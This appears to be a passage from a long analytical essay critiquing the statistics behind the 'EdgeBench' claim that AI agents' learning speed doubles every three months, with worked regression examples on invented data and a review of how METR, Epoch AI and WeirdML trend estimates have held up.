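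The context window made a clearer difference. ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. The larger window raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 mostly had the million-token window, while the GPT models had 256,000 tokens and the other two models had 200,000. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by only 2.2 points after two hours. If the larger window added 5.8 points across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 33 with the smaller window, behind GPT-5.5.

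In one sense, a longer context window should count as better learning, because the agent can use more of its experience. But if the benefit came mainly from remembering more lessons, we would expect it to grow as the lessons accumulated, and it shrank slightly instead. The larger window may help mostly by keeping more of the code and instructions in view from early on. In either case, part of the apparent difference in learning speed between two models may come from a setting that researchers can change.

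### Climbing higher or climbing faster

Even if all the extra points came from learning, newer models might not learn faster in the everyday sense. They could make their progress sooner, or they could take just as long and reach a higher score. We can check this with the hourly scores for all 134 tasks by dividing each model's earlier scores by its score after 12 hours.

| Model | Share of 12-hour score after 2 hours | After 4 hours | 12-hour score |
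|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 89% | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 87% | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 87% | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 70% | 81% | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75% | 87% | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 finished 20 points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but after two hours each was about three quarters of the way to its own final score. Apart from GLM-5.1, these models differ mainly in how high their scores rise. ByteDance Seed's definition of learning speed counts a model as a faster learner if its score rises higher in the same time. That definition is legitimate, but for these models it would be more accurate to say that the stronger ones reach higher scores.

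The scores used to compute the shares include the model's score on its first submission, so a model that scored high at first and improved little would have a large share after two hours without having learned quickly.

The size of GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.4 depends heavily on the measure. After two hours GPT-5.5 had 36.8 points and GPT-5.4 had 29.7, so GPT-5.5's score was 1.24 times as high. GPT-5.4 had 36.5 points after six hours and 38.0 after eight, so by linear interpolation it reached 36.8 at about 6.4 hours. Measured by the time taken to reach that score, GPT-5.5 was 3.2 times as fast.

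Both figures come from the same two curves. They differ so much because the curves flatten, after which a lead of a few points takes hours to make up. The two models came out about seven weeks apart. Over that interval, a ratio of 1.24 would mean doubling in about five months, and a ratio of 3.2 in about one month. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the choice between comparing points and comparing hours changes the doubling time about fivefold. For some pairs the time ratio can't be calculated, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reached 36.8 points in its 12 hours.

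These calculations from the published table are only loose evidence about the doubling claim, because the table covers all 134 tasks, not just the 18 with similar first attempts, and its scores include the starting level. If both GPT models had started at an invented 15 points, GPT-5.5 would have gained 21.8 points and GPT-5.4 14.7, so the ratio of their gains would be 1.48, compared with 1.24 for their scores. GPT-5.4 also had more server failures, especially after the sixth hour. It was within 0.3 points of the target by then, so the late failures can't have changed the time ratio much, though earlier ones may have slowed it down.

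### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Equal token budgets would remove the effect of server speed from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run at the same total of input and output tokens. They also found that a single budget isn't enough, because on all four of their large software tasks, their system trailed the best rival at 175 million tokens but led at 700 million.

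Tokens are an imperfect measure of interaction too, because agents can use them without calling any tools. In one run of a rival system, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens, but the agents continued to 1 billion. They used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. A good study would report tool calls and submissions alongside tokens.

Using one harness for every model is easier. *RSI-Forge* (2026) ran four models in the same version of Claude Code on 120 research environments, changing only the model. Each model had three sessions per environment, and each session started with an empty context. But the later sessions inherited the earlier solution, experiment log and notes, so the model received the earlier work together with the lessons, which is also a problem with EdgeBench's continuous runs.

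One could separate the effects of knowledge and saved work by clearing the workspace between attempts and keeping only the agent's notes. On the 17 tasks of the restart experiment, fresh starts reached 36.1 and continuous runs 43.0. A score of 42 with notes alone would mean that most of the gap came from knowledge, while a score of 37 would mean that most of it came from saved work. The notes would need a strict length limit so that an agent couldn't copy its program into them. Each attempt would also have to be long enough for the agent to rebuild its deleted work, or it might not have time to benefit from what it had learned.

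Moving the agent to a new task is a harder test, because saved work helps little there and only general lessons carry over. When Li and colleagues tried this, experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

To test for a trend, researchers would need to apply these controls to older models as well as the newest one. The most direct check would be to repeat the restart experiment with GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, using attempts of perhaps 20 minutes so that the comparison fits within the two-hour window. If newer models learn faster, the advantage of continuing over starting again should be clearly larger for GPT-5.5.

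## Fitting a growth trend to a handful of release dates

Even if the two-hour gains on EdgeBench measured learning perfectly, the three-month doubling time would come from a line fitted to a few points, and ByteDance Seed gives no uncertainty range for it. A small invented data set is the easiest way to see how wide such a range can be.

### From six releases to a doubling time

If we take logarithms to base 2, one unit on the vertical axis is one doubling. The model is then

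$$\log_2 y_i = a + b\,t_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the gain of model $i$ in points, $t_i$ is its release date in months, $a$ is the height of the line at month 0, and $b$ is the number of doublings per month. The error $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever puts a model above or below the trend. The doubling time is $1/b$.

Suppose six models come out a month and a half apart, with these gains:

| Month | Gain in points | $\log_2$ of gain | Fitted line | Residual |
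|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.58 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.15 | −0.45 |
| 4.5 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 2.72 | +0.18 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 3.1 | 3.28 | −0.18 |
| 7.5 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 3.85 | +0.15 |

A residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. The least-squares method picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Writing $x_i$ for $\log_2 y_i$ and a bar for an average, its slope is

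$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2} = \frac{14.85}{39.375} = 0.377.$$

That is 0.377 doublings per month, or a doubling time of 2.65 months.

The uncertainty of the slope depends on how far the points scatter around the line. The squared residuals add up to 0.393. We divide by $n-2=4$, not by 6, because the fit has already used the data to choose two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The square root of the result is $s=0.313$, so a typical model sits about a third of a doubling away from the trend. The standard error of the slope is

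$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}} = \frac{0.313}{6.275} = 0.050.$$

The 95% interval for the slope extends 2.776 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 when there is a lot of data. This multiplier comes from the t-distribution with $n-2 = 4$ degrees of freedom, and it is larger because six points give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The interval is $0.377 \pm 0.139$, or 0.238 to 0.516 doublings per month.

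Taking the reciprocal of each end of the slope's interval gives a doubling time between 1.9 and 4.2 months. This range extends 0.7 months below the estimate and 1.5 above because a given change in slope changes the reciprocal more when the slope is small. If the scatter were nearly three times as large, the interval for the slope would include zero and the doubling time would have no upper limit.

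The uncertainty compounds over a year. The best estimate of annual growth is a factor of $2^{12 \times 0.377} = 23$, with an interval from about 7 to about 73.

EdgeBench's estimate of a doubling "approximately every three months" could be quite uncertain. With the same standard error and number of points, a slope of one doubling per three months would have an interval of 2.1 to 5.1 months. This is only an illustration, since the real points may be more or less scattered.

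### The shaded band and the next model

Charts usually show the uncertainty as a shaded confidence band around the line. LibreTexts' *Confidence interval for the mean and prediction intervals for a new observation* explains that this band joins the 95% intervals for the true average at each point along the horizontal axis. The band shows where the line might be, and individual models can fall well outside it. A prediction band is wider because it also allows for the scatter of individual models.

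Penn State's *Lesson 8* derives both. At month $t$, the half-widths are

$$2.776\,s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad 2.776\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2}}.$$

The only difference is the extra 1 under the second root, which accounts for the scatter of the new point. Both bands are narrowest at the average release date and widen with distance from it, so they are widest beyond the last release, where people most want to use them.

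In the invented series, the line predicts a gain of 21 points for a model released at month 9, with a confidence band from 12 to 37 points and a prediction band from 9 to 49.

With more data, the width of the confidence band shrinks towards zero, but the width of the prediction band does not. In Penn State's example, based on 107 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, the average wait after a 4.8-minute eruption is between 83 and 87 minutes, but the 95% interval for a single wait is 72 to 99 minutes.

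The band in *EdgeBench* is a confidence band, so it isn't a forecast of what the next model will do, and a new model that lands outside it doesn't refute the trend. Prediction bands need more care because, according to a University of Texas guide to using statistics, they are less robust when the scatter isn't normally distributed. Six points are far too few to check whether it is.

### A high R² and a score that stops at 100

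$R^2$ is high whenever the total rise is large compared with the scatter, and it measures fit only over the months that already have data. The invented series' $R^2$ of 0.93 is therefore weaker support for exponential growth than it seems.

The maximum possible score also limits how long the trend can continue. Suppose the invented models could gain at most 93 points, as on the 18 EdgeBench tasks. The last invented model gained 16, so the gain could double only about two and a half more times. The fitted line reaches 93 points seven months after the last release.

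An S-shaped curve that levels off at 93 avoids this problem. To fit one, replace $\log_2 y$ with $\ln\big(y/(93-y)\big)$ and draw a straight line as before. Converted back to the original logarithms, this curve also has an $R^2$ of 0.93. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the first 7.5 months, but then they part:

| | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ on the six releases | 0.93 | 0.93 |
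| Gain six months after the last release | 69 points | 46 points |
| Gain a year after the last release | 332 points (impossible) | 78 points |

So anyone extrapolating has to choose between the curves on other grounds. If scores level off only because they have reached the test's maximum, learning hasn't necessarily slowed down.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted an exponential (log-linear) trend to these horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point out that METR's exponential has an $R^2$ of 0.98, but that an S-curve also fits the 15 leading models well. On the S-curve, growth had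 already begun to slow when they wrote, with the inflection point in June 2025.

Ge and colleagues measured fit by the squared error of the horizons themselves, and the S-curve's error was less than a tenth of the exponential's. This comparison favors the S-curve, because METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimize different errors, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

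Their S-curve's forecast soon proved too low. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling must have been around four hours. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The S-curve fit past data closely but still forecast badly, though this doesn't establish that the exponential is right.

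### Counting only the leaders

Researchers who want to follow the frontier often fit the trend only to models that set a record. This makes the trend rise even if there is no progress.

If ten equally good models have measured scores that differ only through normally distributed noise, the record ends up 1.54 standard deviations above the true level on average, as with the best of ten submissions in a single run. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, so that a true gain of 10 points is often measured as 7 or 14, the record rises by about 0.8 of a doubling even though the models have not improved.

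*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studies the same effect in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where companies could test many versions of a model in private. It estimates that picking the best of $N$ identical versions inflates the score by $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 50 versions, that is 17.7 rating points. The formula is an upper bound, and the exact average is about 14 points. For ten models, the formula gives 2.15 standard deviations, while the exact average is 1.54.

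EdgeBench fits its trend to the top two models at each date, which slightly reduces the effect. If ten models are equally good, the average of the best two scores is 1.27 standard deviations above their true level, or about 0.6 of a doubling with the same noise.

Selection of this size can't account for all three doublings between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, but it could still distort the estimated growth rate. If 0.8 of the three doublings were due to luck, the remaining 2.2 over 221 days would give a doubling time of about 99 days instead of 74.

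Even this is probably too pessimistic. Once new models beat old ones by much more than the noise, luck has less effect on the record because the old models are no longer close to it. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a related result for several models tested on the same growing set of data. The bias from picking the best model builds up early, while the models are close together, and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. More tasks and more runs per model therefore help, because they reduce the noise relative to the gaps between models.

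The main problem with a rule that counts only records is that it can include or exclude a model based on a small lead. METR (2026) says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, given error bars of about a factor of two in each direction.

*On the Records* (2017) found in a study of elite marathon running that record-setting results alone can hide much of the structure of the underlying process.

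The obvious check for selection is to fit all the models too. If both lines have about the same slope, selection isn't producing the trend, although the second line describes the typical release instead of the best one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its analysis with every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not it set a record, and its broad conclusions held. EdgeBench's chart already includes the other models, so ByteDance Seed could report the slope for all models without running anything new.

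### How much depends on each release

With so few points, leaving out one model can widen the confidence interval a lot even if the estimate changes little. In the invented series, leaving out one release at a time gives doubling times between 2.5 and 2.9 months. The 95% interval is fairly informative when all the releases are included. Without the last one, the estimate is 2.9 months and the interval runs from 1.7 to 8.4 months, which includes both very fast and rather slow growth.

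The starting date has a larger effect on the estimate. Starting the series at month 3 instead of month 0 would shorten the doubling time from 2.65 months to 2.1 and raise growth over a year from 23-fold to 51-fold. ByteDance Seed's criterion for starting in September 2025 is sensible, but other researchers could reasonably choose a date a few months earlier or later, so it would help to see the slope for several starting dates.

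Releases are also unevenly spaced. Suppose the first of the six models came out at month 0 and the other five between months 5.5 and 7.5. The standard error formula would give nearly the same result as for evenly spaced releases, because the dates are about as spread out. But the slope would depend almost entirely on the first model. An error of up to half a doubling in that model's gain could move the estimated doubling time from 2.65 months to anywhere between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 2.35 to 3.0 for evenly spaced releases.

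Epoch AI notes that a cluster of releases can also make progress look faster. It interpolates between records to get a value for every day, so that months with many releases don't count for more than months with few. The interpolated values add no new evidence, so treating them as independent observations would make the standard error far too small.

The usual formulas assume that the errors are independent, but errors for models from the same developer aren't. Two successive versions may share training data, a base model and a harness, so if one is above the trend, the other probably is too. In the extreme case, each neighboring pair in the invented series would count as a single observation. Averaging the pairs leaves three points and a doubling time of 2.9 months, close to the original. But with one degree of freedom, the t-multiplier is 12.7 and the interval for the slope runs from −0.14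 to 0.84 doublings per month, so these data wouldn't rule out zero growth.

Real model families are less closely tied than that, so the number of independent points is probably between three and six. The EdgeBench comparison with the best-documented numbers is between two GPT models, so a useful check is whether the slope holds when all of one developer's models are left out, not just one model.

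### Noise in the measured gains

The gains are themselves estimates, and errors in the smallest ones affect the doubling time most. Suppose the gains behind EdgeBench's eightfold ratio were 6 and 48 points. With an error of up to two points in the larger gain, the 74-day doubling time could range from 72 to 75 days, while the same error in the smaller gain could put it anywhere from 62 to 85 days.

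Weak models at the start of the series are therefore a problem, because their logarithms are noisy and their early dates give them a strong influence on the slope. One can give noisier points less weight in the fit, but Kwa and colleagues found that this made little difference for METR's data.

A single point on the trend can depend on very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. The estimate fell by 40%, from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of a handful of research tasks on which the model had done very well. Lowering the last point in the invented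 series by 40% would lengthen its doubling time from 2.65 to about 3.3 months.

Bootstrapping measures how much the choice of tasks matters. For the EdgeBench trend, each repetition would draw 18 tasks at random from the 18, allowing repeats, so some tasks would appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn task, it would also draw three runs from each model's three, again allowing repeats. It would then recalculate every model's gain, pick the top two models at each date again, and refit the line. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes would form an interval.

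Each draw should repeat the selection step, since otherwise the interval leaves out the luck involved in becoming a leader. Each draw should also use the same tasks for all models. If a draw contains many hard tasks, every model's gain then falls, and much of that change cancels out in the slope. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in their slope than in any single horizon because the errors on individual models, though their error bars are wide, are highly correlated.

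Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, comes from 10,000 resamples, each drawing groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs. The set of models stays fixed. The t-interval instead takes the measured values as given and is based on how far the models scatter around the line. Neither interval includes every source of uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models in a separate check, and said they had little confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 alone because it rested on only seven frontier models.

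Resampling can't fix a scale on which equal ratios represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. EdgeBench may have a similar problem, because nobody knows whether doubling a gain from 5 to 10 points takes as much extra learning as doubling it from 40 to 80.

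### Testing for a change of pace

Fitting a single line assumes that the growth rate stayed the same. In the invented series, a line through the first three releases gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, and a line through the last three gives 2.7 months. On a chart, this would look like a clear acceleration.

The Chow test checks whether two lines fit enough better than one to justify the extra slope and intercept. Susmel (2023), in *Forecasting, Prediction and Model Selection*, lays out the steps. Fit one line to all the data and add up the squared residuals ($R_1$), then fit separate lines before and after the suspected break and add up theirs ($R_2$). For $n$ points, the test statistic is

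$$F = \frac{(R_1-R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)}.$$

Here $R_1=0.393$ and $R_2=0.283$, so $F=0.39$. With six points, $F$ would have to exceed 19 to be significant at the 5% level, so the apparent acceleration is well within what chance would produce. But this is very weak evidence against a real acceleration, because the test could detect one only if fitting two lines removed more than 95% of the squared error left by a single line.

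The standard threshold is also valid only if the researcher chose the break date before looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one will find a large $F$ more often by chance. In their analysis of TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared their largest $F$ with the largest values from 3,000 simulated series that had no break. They also chose the break date again in every bootstrap draw, which widened the 95% interval for the later doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0. A study that picks the date from the data and then holds it fixed will report an interval that is too narrow.

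### Forecasts made in advance

The best test of a trend is whether it predicts models that were not used to fit it. One can imitate this test with old data by fitting the earlier models and predicting the later ones. A line through the first four invented releases predicts logarithms of 3.25 and 3.80 for the last two, close to the actual values of 3.1 and 4.0. Epoch AI used the same idea to compare eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors on later ones, added one more model and repeated. Then it left out single data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

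Researchers who run such a test have usually seen the later data, which may influence the curves they try. Registering a forecast before the next models come out avoids this. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends setting the criteria beforehand and testing a method against reasonable alternatives. For learning speed, this would mean fixing the tasks, the harness, the two-hour budget and the rule for which models to include, and writing down the results expected under continued doubling and under no change.

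One more release would often not be enough to show whether the trend is continuing. In the invented series, the prediction interval for month 9 runs from 9 to 49 points, so a model that gained 16 points, no more than the last one, would still fit the trend. By month 12, the lower end of the interval has risen to just under 17, and a gain of 16 would be evidence against the trend. Telling exponential growth from the S-curve would take longer still, because at month 12 the exponential reaches 47 points and the S-curve 36, both well within the interval.

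## How earlier doubling times from release dates have held up

EdgeBench's trend is based on nine months of releases. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index of general capability cover years of releases, though they don't measure learning speed. Enough models have come out since the first estimates to check how well growth rates estimated over short periods match later releases.

### From success rates to a time horizon

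Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from single steps that take a second to projects that take 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at them, and each AI model got about eight tries per task. For each model, the researchers then fitted

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t=h$ the formula gives 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. With natural logarithms and $\beta=1$, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

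The horizons increased from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. A line fitted to their logarithms gave a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months). Fitting only the 2024 models gave 143 days (just under five months). o3 was also further above the long trend than chance would easily explain ($p=0.006$), a sign that growth may have sped up.

### Seven months or five

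Extending both rates from o3 shows which was the better forecast. The forecasts below start at 121 minutes, o3's horizon on the task suite that METR (2026) enlarged in January. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is METR's, as cited by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Forecast, 207-day doubling | Forecast, 143-day doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
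|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.9 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.2 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.4 hours | 8.4 hours | about 12 hours (5–66) |

The short window's forecast was closer all three times, even though the comparison favored the long window because o3 was already above the long window's trend line. This is fairly weak evidence, because the intervals are wide enough to include every forecast in the table and the three estimates share most of their tasks.

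The long-run trend soon proved too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026, made when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. The trend implied a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster raised the median to 24 in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by February 2026.

The rest of that forecast would be hard to check with the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite had too few tasks that the best models failed, and adding easy tasks wouldn't help. As *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, a 98% success rate on 82 tasks of up to four minutes provides almost no information about a model whose horizon is many hours long. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration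 in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

### The same models on different tasks

METR's January update changed its doubling-time estimates without relying on new models. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

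The new estimates were lower for old models and higher for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

The new estimate of 131 days is only two days inside the old interval, and the old estimate of 165 days is outside the new one. Even this comparison overstates the agreement, because METR's intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites shared most of their tasks.

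These differences change forecasts substantially. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a 131-day doubling time gives about 42 hours by the end of 2026, while an 89-day doubling time gives about 114 hours.

METR replaced the suite again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also say in the title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the original result was seven months. Four months is close to METR's January figure for models since 2023.

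### The break in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index measures progress in points per year, so it has no doubling time.

Epoch AI fitted a single straight line, and then two lines joined at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

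Epoch AI compared the two fits using two standard criteria that penalize additional parameters, AIC and BIC. The fit with the break scored better on both, by a ratio of 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. For a sample of only 17 points, statisticians often use a version of AIC with a heavier penalty, which would cut the AIC ratio to about 4 to 1. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 resamples of the record-setting models, and the fit with the break scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. A separate bootstrap, which reselected the record-setting models each time, gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

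The date of the break is less certain than its 90% interval suggests. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, but the interval ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first of them. This may be because the two lines are required to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, two connected lines can fit the jump only by bending upward earlier. In its later comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning and other models, with a jump between them, forecast best across three of its four measures.

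Epoch AI's refit using data from 1 September 2026 gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Newer models also allow a rough test of the older rates. The forecasts below start from Gemini 3 Pro, the last model to set a record in the earlier analysis, which scores 153.1 in the newer data.

| Assumed growth | 9 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year (after the break) | 161.7 | 165.2 |
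| 12.7 points a year (average over all four years) | 160.1 | 163.0 |
| 8.3 points a year (before the break) | 157.7 | 159.6 |
| **Actual record** | **162.5** | **162.5** |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June, and the short-window forecast looks best on that date. No model in the index had beaten it by September, when the forecast from the four-year average looks best. Records rise in steps, so a check on the day of a new record favors fast forecasts, and slower ones look better the longer the record stands. The pre-break rate gave forecasts that were too low on both dates. The forecasts from the other two rates fall within Fable 5's 90% interval (159.3 to 165.8) on both dates, so this test can't show which of the two is more accurate.

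In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which changed its uncertainty estimates. The intervals here come from the earlier version.

Another acceleration may have begun since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). He grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no change in the growth rate. This estimate also rests on about a year of data, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

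### Ten models and seventeen tasks

WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognizing a shape from scattered points. Its creator converted the results into time horizons for ten successive leading models, from GPT-4 at about 24 minutes in June 2023 to Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours in February 2026. The time horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

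That agrees well with METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. But the human times for WeirdML's 17 tasks are four language models' estimates of how long a researcher would need, not measurements, and the estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. The benchmark's creator made his own estimates for three tasks, which were three to eight times lower. Adjusting all the times to match his lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8), almost at the edge of the first interval, which reflects the choice of tasks but not a systematic error in the human times.

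WeirdML was also the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily fail to show up in the data.

### Objections to the trends

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its measurements of how long they take humans come from a small, biased sample. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

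The complaint about human times weakens the horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's testers were three times too slow on every task, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

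But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. In the January suite, METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Those 31 tasks largely determine the newest models' horizons.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on the less messy ones. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that the tasks are unrealistic, though all of them still had automatic scoring. The choice of tasks can also matter a lot, even within programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, the doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days measured on METR's own tasks for 2024 models.

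In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trends with records of real work. He argues that from June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him on the level of the time horizon. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably no more than a few hours. That is far below the 12 hours Opus 4.6 reached on METR's tasks eight months earlier. Growth looks different at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). The length of task they complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original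 trend. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have given their agents different kinds of work by October.

Old and new models are also hard to compare because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the January suite. It left out the rest partly because some were no longer publicly available and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed a different harness. To cover the whole period since 2019, METR combined old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this only partly resolves the problem because the earliest models never attempted the new tasks.

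The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found might also make growth appear to accelerate, since horizons can rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without much improvement in the models. Leading models passed through that range between early 2023 and late 2024, about when growth seemed to speed up. But growth stayed fast above that range. Between February and November 2025, the leading horizon rose from one hour to 5.3 hours, doubling every 113 days.

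### How far the estimates moved

| Estimate | First value (interval) | Later value | Cause of the change | Inside the first interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 207 days (166–240) | 196 days | New models | Yes |
| METR, since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days | New tasks | Barely |
| METR, since 2024 | 143 days (none given) | 109, then 89 days | New models, then new tasks | Can't tell |
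| Epoch index, after the break | 15.5 points a year (13–18) | 14 | New models, different split | Yes |
| Epoch index, before the break | 8.3 points a year (6–11) | 6 | Different split and starting date | At the edge |
| WeirdML | 4.8 months (3.8–5.8) | 5.7 months | Adjusted human times | Barely |

METR's long-window doubling time was the most stable estimate in the table, but it made the worse forecasts. It shortened by only 5% as the 2025 models were added, because a few new points barely change the slope of a line that starts in 2019. During those months, horizons were growing nearly twice as fast as the line. An estimate from a long window stays steady whether or not the growth rate has changed, and its interval doesn't account for that possibility.

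METR's doubling time estimated from 2024 onward gave better forecasts but changed much more. Adding new models shortened it by 24%, and adding new tasks brought the total reduction to 38%. The same proportional change would shorten EdgeBench's three-month doubling time to 1.9 months or lengthen it to 4.8. A change of that size wouldn't be surprising, because EdgeBench covers a shorter period than any estimate in the table and has only 18 tasks, about as many as WeirdML.

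## Earthborne Rangers: repeated play of an unfamiliar board game

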